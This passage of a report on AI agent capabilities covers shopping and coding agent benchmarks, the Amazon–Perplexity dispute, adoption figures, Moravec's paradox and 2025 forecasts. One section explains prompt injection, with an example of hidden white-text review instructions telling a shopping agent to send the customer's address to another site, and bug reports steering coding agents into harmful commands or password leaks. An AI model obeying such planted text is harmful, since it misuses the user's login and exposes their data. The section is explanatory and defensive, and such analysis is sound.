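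Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt, or about $22.50 for each task it completed, which would be expensive for booking an appointment.

The models in ClawBench were behind the frontier by late 2026. Newer models did better in EverydayBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of 77 tasks (54.55%). But those tasks involved producing research, plans and files, and the agents worked from the command line, so the result doesn't show whether the newer models would get further through a checkout. Even the best agents lost most of their marks on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported.

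In August 2026, Decodo, a company that sells proxies and web-scraping tools, published a broader survey, *Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), which scores 45 tools on ten abilities. Completing a purchase has the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2. The scores mostly reflect what vendors advertise, because a tool scores zero for any ability its documentation doesn't mention. Decodo lists only five tools that lost points after hands-on testing. The survey is therefore good evidence that vendors were reluctant to promise purchases, but weak evidence of how often agents could complete them. Kazlauskas attributes the reluctance to liability for wrong orders.

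### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers who want stable scores have to remove some of what makes the web difficult. About a tenth of the tasks in the original OSWorld depend on live websites, which made some of its 2025 repairs necessary. OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 self-hosted websites, partly to avoid layout changes and anti-bot blocks. The table compares this choice with the live-web tests.

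| Benchmark | How it keeps tests usable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Runs on websites hosted by its developers | Unplanned layout changes and anti-bot blocks |
| Online-Mind2Web | Uses live sites and replaces broken tasks | Sites with strong bot protection |
| ClawBench | Uses live sites and intercepts the final request | Mandatory phone codes, identity checks and payments it can't safely stop |
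| EverydayBench | Checks claims against live pages at the time of judging | Most actions that change something on a site |

Websites that block agents can't explain the low scores on OSWorld 2.0. A future agent could score 90% on that benchmark and still fail on a real travel site that refuses to serve it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Once a site's owner can detect agents, admitting them is a commercial decision. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), it accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on someone's behalf. Amazon also complained of security risks. Perplexity suggested that Amazon's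 motive was different, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. The judge held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban.

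Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next action. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon under the main federal law against hacking. An agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts the site from its developer's servers, might lead to a different result.

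The court also left Amazon free to rely on other kinds of law, such as contract law. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit and accused Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. The latest ruling removed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead, Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). No court had yet decided whether Amazon's terms of use can keep out an agent sent by an Amazon customer.

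Amazon blocked another agent before the courts had settled this. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began turning away Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shop.

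Amazon makes its own browser agent, Nova Act, which shares first place in Decodo's survey, so it isn't opposed to such agents in general. A more capable version of Muse would face the same block. Such failures are evidence about what site owners will permit and don't help decide whether the ability to act autonomously is one general skill.

### Letting approved agents in

A site owner who wants to admit only some agents needs a way to identify them. A program can state its name with each request, but an impostor can give the same name. Digital signatures are harder to fake, and a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth uses them. The agent's developer publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The site checks the signature and applies the owner's rule for that agent. A valid signature identifies the developer, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted a particular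 purchase or that the agent understood the user's instructions.

Shops can also give agents a separate way to buy. Kazlauskas describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe built so that an agent can complete a purchase for a shopper. He also describes a competing standard from Google, whose partners include Walmart and Target. An agent that can send an order as structured data doesn't need to find the checkout button. This gives shopping some of the advantages a terminal gives programming, but only at shops that have joined. Without any change in the underlying model, agents could become reliable at buying from those shops while remaining unreliable everywhere else.

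### Hostile instructions in a page

Even a site that welcomes agents may contain text written by an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions for the agent in a web page, an email or a document. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same input, and nothing in that input reliably separates instructions from information.

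Suppose a user asks an agent to find a well-reviewed kettle. One review contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for shopping assistants to send the customer's address to another site. A person wouldn't notice it, but an agent that reads the page's underlying text would. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it carries it out with the user's login and permissions.

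A low rate of successful attacks is less reassuring than a low rate of ordinary mistakes. If an attack works on 1% of the agents that read a page and 10,000 agents read it, about 100 users are affected. The attacker can also keep rewording the text until it works more often.

The usual protection is to make the agent ask before it does something irreversible. According to Kazlauskas's summary of its documentation, Claude for Chrome uses a classifier to review actions before they run and requires the user's approval for purchases. But of the 35 tools whose vendors clearly document multi-step tasks, 18 have no documented confirmation step, though some may have one that their vendors don't mention.

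Asking for confirmation makes an agent safer but less autonomous. The user has to be available when the agent asks, and has to look closely enough to notice a wrong item or address. This raises the checking time $d$ on every run in the earlier formula for when an agent is worth using. If a purchase would take the user three minutes and checking it takes one, the agent saves at most two minutes. Asking at checkout is also too late if the agent has already typed private information into an earlier form.

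Coding agents read untrusted text too, including bug reports from strangers and the documentation of packages they install. A malicious instruction in a bug report could lead an agent to run a harmful command or reveal a password stored in the project. But a developer can run a coding agent in a container with no passwords and little or no network access, then review its changes before using them. These precautions don't help programmers who run an agent directly on their own machines with all their credentials. Similar isolation is rarely possible for a browser agent, because it needs the user's accounts and access to other people's sites to order groceries or answer email.

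## What use in practice shows

Coding agents sold well in 2025, but records of their use suggest that they began to mature only in 2026, mainly on work that a programmer could check quickly. OpenAI released three browser agents in 2025 and had retired two of them by the end of summer 2026. Part of this difference is that a programmer can discard a bad patch more easily than a shopper can undo a wrong order, which has little to do with the agents' ability.

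### How quickly coding agents spread

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April with a command-line version of Codex. Codex started slowly. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) reports that it had poor Windows support, basic functions that worked much worse than Claude Code's, and about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that it had more than 5 million weekly users by 2 June, and that about a fifth of them were not developers.

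In July, OpenAI announced 8 million weekly users, but that number combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, a new product for office tasks. The announcement also came within days of a new model release and Codex's merger into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. A weekly count also treats someone who tried the app once the same as someone who worked in it every day.

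Hours of use are a better measure of whether a tool has become part of someone's job. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a normal working week, though a small group of very heavy users could account for much of it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people inside OpenAI seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

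Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is the best public record of what customers pay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the prospectus lists revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this comes from businesses that pay for the tokens they use, so a company would pay little if its staff ignored the tool. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

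These totals cover everything people do with Claude, not only coding. Five customers brought in about a quarter of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including AI labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

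The 2025 figures are also weak evidence of lasting demand because Anthropic's operating loss that year was $8.06 billion, well above its revenue. Nobody knows how much customers would have bought at prices that covered the company's costs. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue then rose 45% in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, after growing almost 150% the quarter before. Understanding AI asks whether demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. It is also impossible to tell from revenue growth how many customers left, because new ones can more than replace them.

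### How much agent activity is software work

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the actions agents took through the company's public API. The next largest fields, such as customer service, sales and finance, each account for no more than a few percent. These figures come from almost a million tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, which Claude sorted by field.

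Counting tool calls exaggerates the share of software work, as Anthropic acknowledges, because coding jobs use so many calls. Suppose fixing a bug takes 50 calls and answering a customer takes 5. If each made up half of the calls, agents would be answering ten customers for every bug they fixed. The sample also comes from a single company that concentrated on coding early, so other developers' customers may well use agents differently. Even so, no other field came close to software.

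### How closely programmers supervised their agents

Anthropic found that at the beginning of 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only the longest runs had changed much. The length exceeded by one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow,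 had stalled or was doing too much.

Anthropic believes its models could have handled more independence than people gave them. Its main evidence is that the longest runs grew steadily between model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits had limited how long they let the models run. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

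OpenAI's figures suggest that users had good reason to be careful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed without help only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight hours. By October these rates had risen to the 46% and 35% mentioned earlier, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to hand over. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

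Success also depended heavily on the kind of job. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. So even within one company, these coding agents did worse on some programming than on writing up results. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but the spread is hard to explain with a single general level of "agent" ability.

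An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Take a three-hour task, a success rate of 46% and 20 minutes of checking. By the formula given earlier, the agent then pays as long as the time $r$ needed to repair a failure satisfies

$$r < \frac{0.46 \times 180 - 20}{0.54} \approx 116 \text{ minutes}.$$

A programmer who notices that an agent's work is bad and deletes it loses far less than two hours. Bad work that looks finished is a greater risk. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes can easily take up more than two hours if nobody finds them until later.

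### Whether programmers got more done

In the best-known controlled test, AI made programmers slower. In METR's randomized trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial took place in early 2025, and most of the developers used an AI code editor called Cursor, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Code or later models.

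METR began a larger trial that August and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part before now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR also considered the data unreliable because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger. The developers' reluctance to work without AI, even when they were paid to take part, suggests that they valued it, but the first trial showed that developers can like a tool that slows them down.

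The same warning applies to a survey in OpenAI's November report. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the survey had 101 respondents and that the trade was hypothetical.

Studies that count output find large increases in activity. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Mint reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

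One explanation for the gap between activity and releases is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes up a fraction $f$ of the time needed for a release and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

An increase of 180% corresponds to $k = 2.8$. If coding made up 36% of the work, releases would come 1.3 times as often, which happens to match the 30% increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. This calculation assumes that the rest of the work, which is deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it, gets no faster. The match does not establish the real value of $f$, and developers might also be splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing code that they never release.

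METR has also tried to measure results instead of activity at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

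Coding agents were therefore in everyday use by the end of 2025, but they had not passed all three tests of maturity. Their errors were comparatively easy to find and reverse. Customers had been paying for them for less than a year, and the company selling them was losing money. There is little sign that the agents could finish substantial work unattended. According to OpenAI's September report, even its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the agents' total working time did not exceed the research staff's until June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Research acceleration* that agentic engineering "really took off" at OpenAI in 2026, as it had for nearly everyone else.

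By autumn 2026 the case for coding agents was much stronger. Paid use had lasted well over a year and had continued through a quarter in which Anthropic made an operating profit. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, although OpenAI was paying itself. But agents succeed at 35% to 46% of tasks that take a person half a day, so someone still has to check every result.

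### From Operator to Atlas

OpenAI's browser agents had a much less steady history over the same period. Operator, released in January 2025 as a research preview, could scroll, click and type on websites. OpenAI later replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with a version of o3 trained to operate computer interfaces, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*. The upgraded Operator still had no direct access to a terminal, even though o3 was good at coding. As the interface experiments showed, text tools could more than double an agent's success on some kinds of work.

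ChatGPT agent filled that gap in July 2025. It combined Operator's browsing with OpenAI's research tool and a terminal. OpenAI shut Operator down soon afterwards. In October the company tried another approach with Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT. Its agent could carry out tasks on the page the user had open.

Atlas lasted less than a year. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the browser on 9 August. By then it had promised versions for Windows, iOS and Android but released only the one for macOS, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026). Its functions moved to three places:

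- The ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts, fill in saved passwords and download files.
- An extension for Google Chrome put ChatGPT and Codex in a panel beside the page.
- A separate browser on OpenAI's servers let agents complete tasks remotely.

According to BGR, James Sun of OpenAI said the company was closing its ChatGPT Atlas browser because getting people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the one they already used. He also said that building a browser didn't play to OpenAI's strengths, which are its models and agents. None of the reasons he gave was that the agent worked badly. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes the move as consolidation by a company that was cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic.

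Other evidence supports Sun's account, although a company has obvious reasons not to blame its own technology. OpenAI merged the separate Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app at the same time, when Codex had millions of users and was growing fast, so losing a separate app doesn't prove that a product failed. Atlas was also harder to adopt than a coding agent. A programmer can install Codex next to an existing editor and try it on one bug, whereas Atlas users had to move their everyday browsing. The closure is therefore fairly good evidence that people didn't want a new browser, but much weaker evidence about how well its agent performed.

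OpenAI's next attempt, Dots, depends less on the screen. Launched in September 2026, it is an assistant that keeps working on its own cloud computer after the user closes the conversation. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, Dots can use more than 10,000 plugins, including ones for Gmail, Slack and the grocery service Instacart. Like the shopping protocols described earlier, a plugin can let an agent bypass the web page.

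On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from plans costing at least $100 a month to the $20 Plus plan. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily raised usage limits at the same time and made Dots free for large companies until 13 January 2027. Early user numbers would therefore be weak evidence of whether people will keep paying. Dots still asks for confirmation before important actions, but it now asks less often about things the user has already allowed.

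### Work that users can check and undo

Coding agents might have spread first even if browser agents had been just as capable, partly because checking code is quick compared with writing it. A test suite can check hours of programming in minutes, and a programmer can read the changes before accepting them. Checking that an agent has put the right flight in the basket takes a minute, but booking it might have taken the user only ten.

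Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A patch does no harm until someone merges it, so the three-hour programming task could be worth delegating at a success rate of 46%, about half the rate required in the earlier example of a wrong order. Software loses much of this protection once it reaches customers. In Anthropic's study, actions that deploy fixes to live web applications have some of the highest average risk scores in the sample.

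The same study estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. This fits the idea that people mostly used agents where mistakes were easy to fix. But the 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of tasks that included an irreversible action could be higher. If an agent makes 49 harmless calls and then places an order in every task, only 2% of its actions are irreversible, even though every task ends in a purchase.

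Another explanation, from *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, is that the people who build coding agents are also their first users. According to the essay, the teams that improve the models use the agents to write the code for the next models, so they notice the agents' faults and have a strong reason to fix them. AI researchers also book flights and file expenses, but they spend much less time on those tasks.

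Anthropic's internal record fits this explanation well, since its staff needed to intervene less as their success rate rose. OpenAI's record fits it less well. Its researchers are programmers too, yet most made only modest use of coding agents until 2026, months after outsiders had started paying for such tools. According to Huxiu, OpenAI at first treated Codex as a research project and gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT. Employing programmers evidently wasn't enough, and it also mattered whether a company made coding a priority.

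Reversible work and expert users can explain why people bought coding agents sooner, but not why browser agents did badly in tests without customers. Operator failed more than a third of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, where mistakes had no consequences. Its weaknesses were real, and they mattered more when customers used it because mistakes on the web could then do harm. But the order in which the products succeeded is poor evidence against the capability ladder, because a model equally skilled at coding and browser use would still have been more useful to programmers.

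OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how often people keep an agent's work on spreadsheets, draft emails and other files that are as easy to discard as a patch. This would help show whether general agents started late because they lacked skill or because their mistakes do more harm. If users accepted that work about as often as they accept code, the risks of acting on the web would explain more of the delay than a lack of skill would.

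## Moravec's paradox and the forecasts of 2025

Coding agents may have matured first because seeing and pointing are harder for machines than reasoning, an idea that goes back to Moravec's paradox, an observation from robotics. This explanation fits the clicks that computer-use agents missed in 2024, but not how quickly those agents improved afterwards. Forecasters who expected slow progress for this reason underestimated how well agents would do on short desktop tasks in 2025. Others overestimated what agents would achieve, particularly on long office tasks.

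### The observation and its evolutionary explanation

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, gives the example of building a robot that can beat chess grandmasters, where getting the robot to physically move the pieces is harder than getting it to choose the moves.

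Early AI research followed this pattern. A 1956 program, Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work of formal logic. Ten years later, an MIT laboratory gave some undergraduates a summer project to write a program that could describe the objects in a picture. According to computer scientist Yu Su's *Computer Use* (2025), the project lasted for years, and programs became good at describing images only in the 2010s.

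Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have had about a billion years to develop, so people see and walk without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He believed reasoning only seems especially difficult because people haven't had long to get good at it.

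*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* points out that many people now use the name for a broader claim, that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. Only Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement gives a reason to expect trouble with screens.

### Applying the paradox to computer use

Su described computer use in 2025 as a modern version of the paradox. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet computer-use agents completed only 30% to 60% of the mostly simple tasks in benchmarks such as OSWorld. Many practical uses, he estimated, would need a success rate of about 95%. Combined with Moravec's explanation, the argument goes like this:

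1. Abilities that natural selection has refined for a long time feel easy to people and are hard to build into machines.
2. Clicking through a form rests mainly on vision and pointing, which are old abilities.
3. Programming rests mainly on abstract reasoning, which is recent.
4. Machines should therefore master programming before they master forms.

Coding agents did come first, but that doesn't show the premises are true. Su himself argues that an interface shows only part of a hidden program, whose rules the agent has to work out, and he doesn't blame vision for most of the difficulty. One shop asks for an address before payment, while another takes payment first and then creates an account. A GitHub issue is called a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello. An agent also doesn't know which brands a customer usually buys, or whose approval an employee needs for a purchase.

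In 2025, Aggarwal and Welleck came closer to the argument above. They attributed the weakness of computer-use agents mainly to limited visual grounding, and partly to the agents' failure to make full use of the programming environment. Their results also showed how much the agents struggled with procedures, so their work only partly supports the idea that vision was the problem.

### How well the premises hold up

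Menus and windows are only a few decades old, so nobody has inherited a talent for using them, though people read them with a much older visual system. But a screen removes much of what makes seeing and moving difficult in the physical world. The picture is flat and sharp, and the harness puts the pointer exactly where the model specifies, so there is no hand to control.

Machines also quickly learned to find things on a screen once developers worked on it. The best reported score on ScreenSpot-Pro more than quadrupled in under two years, whereas machines took about five decades to learn to describe ordinary pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since models in 2025 could build on earlier vision research.

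Removing the need to see isn't enough to make an agent reliable, which suggests that vision isn't the main obstacle. Agents on WebArena could read pages as text, yet METR estimated that their time horizons there were about 50 times shorter than in software. More recently, *GUI vs. CLI* tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best agent that used only the screen passed 59.1% of them, while the best command-line agent with the original set of ready-made commands passed 48.2%. Those commands may have lacked functions that the tasks needed, so the result doesn't prove that screens are easier for agents to use.

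The failures had also changed by 2026. Misread screens caused few of them on WeaveBench, and agents often missed information on long desktop tasks.

Narayanan disputes the other half of the argument, that abstract reasoning is a separate skill and easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks but worked only in narrow settings with a complete set of rules. Reasoning about law or scientific research also takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually consider hard for AI.

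Success in a closed setting such as chess may reveal little about a machine's ability to do other work. Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of time horizons to chess. The calculation implied that machines in the early 1990s could already handle tasks lasting hours or days, although those machines could not have done a day of office work.

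Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers may limit AI reasoning more than any biological factor does. A program can play millions of chess games and get immediate feedback on each result, but nobody can give it quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. On this view, software tests are enough to explain why coding agents matured early, without any account of the human brain. The lack of verifiers would also explain why agents that work entirely through text still overlook requirements that no test covers.

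### Which tasks researchers choose to study

Narayanan's broader objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would require sampling from all tasks and comparing how hard each one is for people and for machines. He argues that researchers instead pay attention to the tasks that interest them. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other.

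A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Take 100 tasks, with 25 in each of these groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, 25 discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, 25 discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

Across all 100 tasks, how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for machines. But of the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, 30 are hard for people, and 25 of those (83%) are easy for machines. The paradox would therefore seem to hold among the discussed tasks, even though there is no such relationship across all 100.

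This objection makes the paradox a poor explanation of why coding agents matured before computer-use agents, because a pattern that researchers created by choosing their examples can't have caused that order.

The best reply draws on Ege Erdil's earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), which gives two conditions for an ability to be especially hard to replicate in AI. The ability must have evolved long ago, and being better at it must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Neither condition depends on what AI researchers find interesting. Communication seems to be an exception because it is old, but Erdil argues that being better at it gave an animal little advantage when its companions were bad at it.

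Erdil also explains that natural selection could have improved the brain's general design and its way of learning, but not each connection separately. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. People inherit an efficient way to learn to see, but they still have to learn what a dropdown menu does.

Erdil suggests estimating how much evolution has refined an ability by comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. Nearly everyone walks competently, but mathematicians differ enormously in ability, so mathematics should be easier to automate than walking. In December 2024 he used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate software engineering relatively early.

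That prediction held up well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of evolution. Erdil also expected early automation of coding because GitHub provides abundant training data, and the data alone could explain the result. Nor do his conditions clearly imply that office software would be hard to automate. Using a spreadsheet is a recent skill, and it relies far less on the senses and muscles than plumbing or surgery, which he expected to resist automation. The most careful version of the paradox therefore gives little reason to expect a large gap between coding and computer use.

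### AI 2027's benchmark predictions

Forecasts offer another way to test the explanations, because the explanations imply different rates of improvement in computer use. If perception is very hard for machines, progress should have been slow whatever developers did, but if the problem was a lack of data and verifiers, scores could rise quickly once developers supplied them.

The best-known forecast is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025 that describes AI progress month by month. Its first chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", predicted that personal assistants able to order food or add up a budget spreadsheet would struggle to find many users, while coding agents would begin to change the programming profession. Two footnotes predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, up from 38% for Operator, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

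*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) reported that the best scores by mid-July were 45.2% and about 75%. A co-author of the scenario replied there that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, but agreed that the results suggested slightly slower progress.

The OSWorld prediction was only roughly a month late, with some doubt about whether the test was the same. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on 29 September and that Agent S3, a framework using GPT-5, scored 70% on 3 October. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task, which is more generous than the single attempt most users would expect. Both results come from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. The repairs had moved scores in both directions, lowering Operator's from 38% to 31% and raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28% to 36%.

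The coding prediction was further off. AI Futures Project put the starting score at 72% and expected it to rise 13 points by the end of August. It rose 2.5 points, to 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. At the end of 2025 the best score was about 81%, still below the forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. It judged that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. As predicted, computer-use agents had struggled to find users. Coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable than expected, and Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025.

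Other coding measures looked better. The length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time had grown 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model predicted. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as the line the group actually published, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they acknowledged the error and reported both numbers.

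The SWE-bench miss may reflect the benchmark's limits more than those of coding agents. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 84% for a model that had never seen the answers, just below the predicted 85%. The miss is therefore weak evidence that coding ability progressed more slowly than computer use.

### Too cautious and too bold

In a survey, 421 people made similar predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, up from a starting score of 24.5%. The actual score was 72.6%, so even this optimistic group underestimated progress.

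Some people with low forecasts gave a reason that closely resembles Moravec's paradox. They thought OSWorld needed multimodal skills, such as understanding images, that language models tend to lack. People with high forecasts, whom the outcome favours, tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that more staff and effort would solve.

Epoch AI adds that the cautious argument was overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Perhaps agents beat the forecast partly by typing commands, in which case the high score is weaker evidence of how well they interpret images. By mid-2026, however, GPT-5.5 completed more than three quarters of the tasks using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so difficulty with images would not have kept that model below 60%.

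The same forecasters were too optimistic about coding. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual result was 80.9%. They had therefore expected the SWE-bench Verified score to exceed the OSWorld score by 28 points, and the gap turned out to be about 8. That smaller gap is partly due to using an OSWorld result with repeated attempts. With the 66.3% that Epoch AI originally recorded for OSWorld, the gap would be about 15 points, still much smaller than expected.

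Epoch AI's own forecast was too bold. In spring 2025, when the best OSWorld score was 42.5%, it predicted in a footnote to an article on time horizons that the benchmark would be close to saturated, with scores above 85%, by the end of the year. That would have required a gain of more than 42 points in about eight months. No single model without a separate channel for code had an official score above 85% until August 2026, when one reached 86.0%.

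| Forecast | Deadline | OSWorld: forecast and result | SWE-bench Verified: forecast and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | End of August 2025 | 65%; about 62% a month late | 85%; 74.5% |
| Survey median | End of 2025 | 60%; 72.6% | 88%; 80.9% |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Above 85%; 72.6% | No forecast |

The OSWorld results in the table come from the repaired version of the benchmark or from a leaderboard that had changed since the forecasts. They are reliable enough to show that progress was quick, but a difference of a few points means little.

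### Patel's case for slow progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more detailed case for caution in June 2025. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would be able to ask an agent to do their taxes, and it would search email, Slack and Amazon orders, request missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the form.

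Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, predicted otherwise because training attempts would be long, there was little multimodal data on computer use, and even simple methods take years to get right. These reasons all concern training and would hold even if vision were not inherently harder than reasoning.

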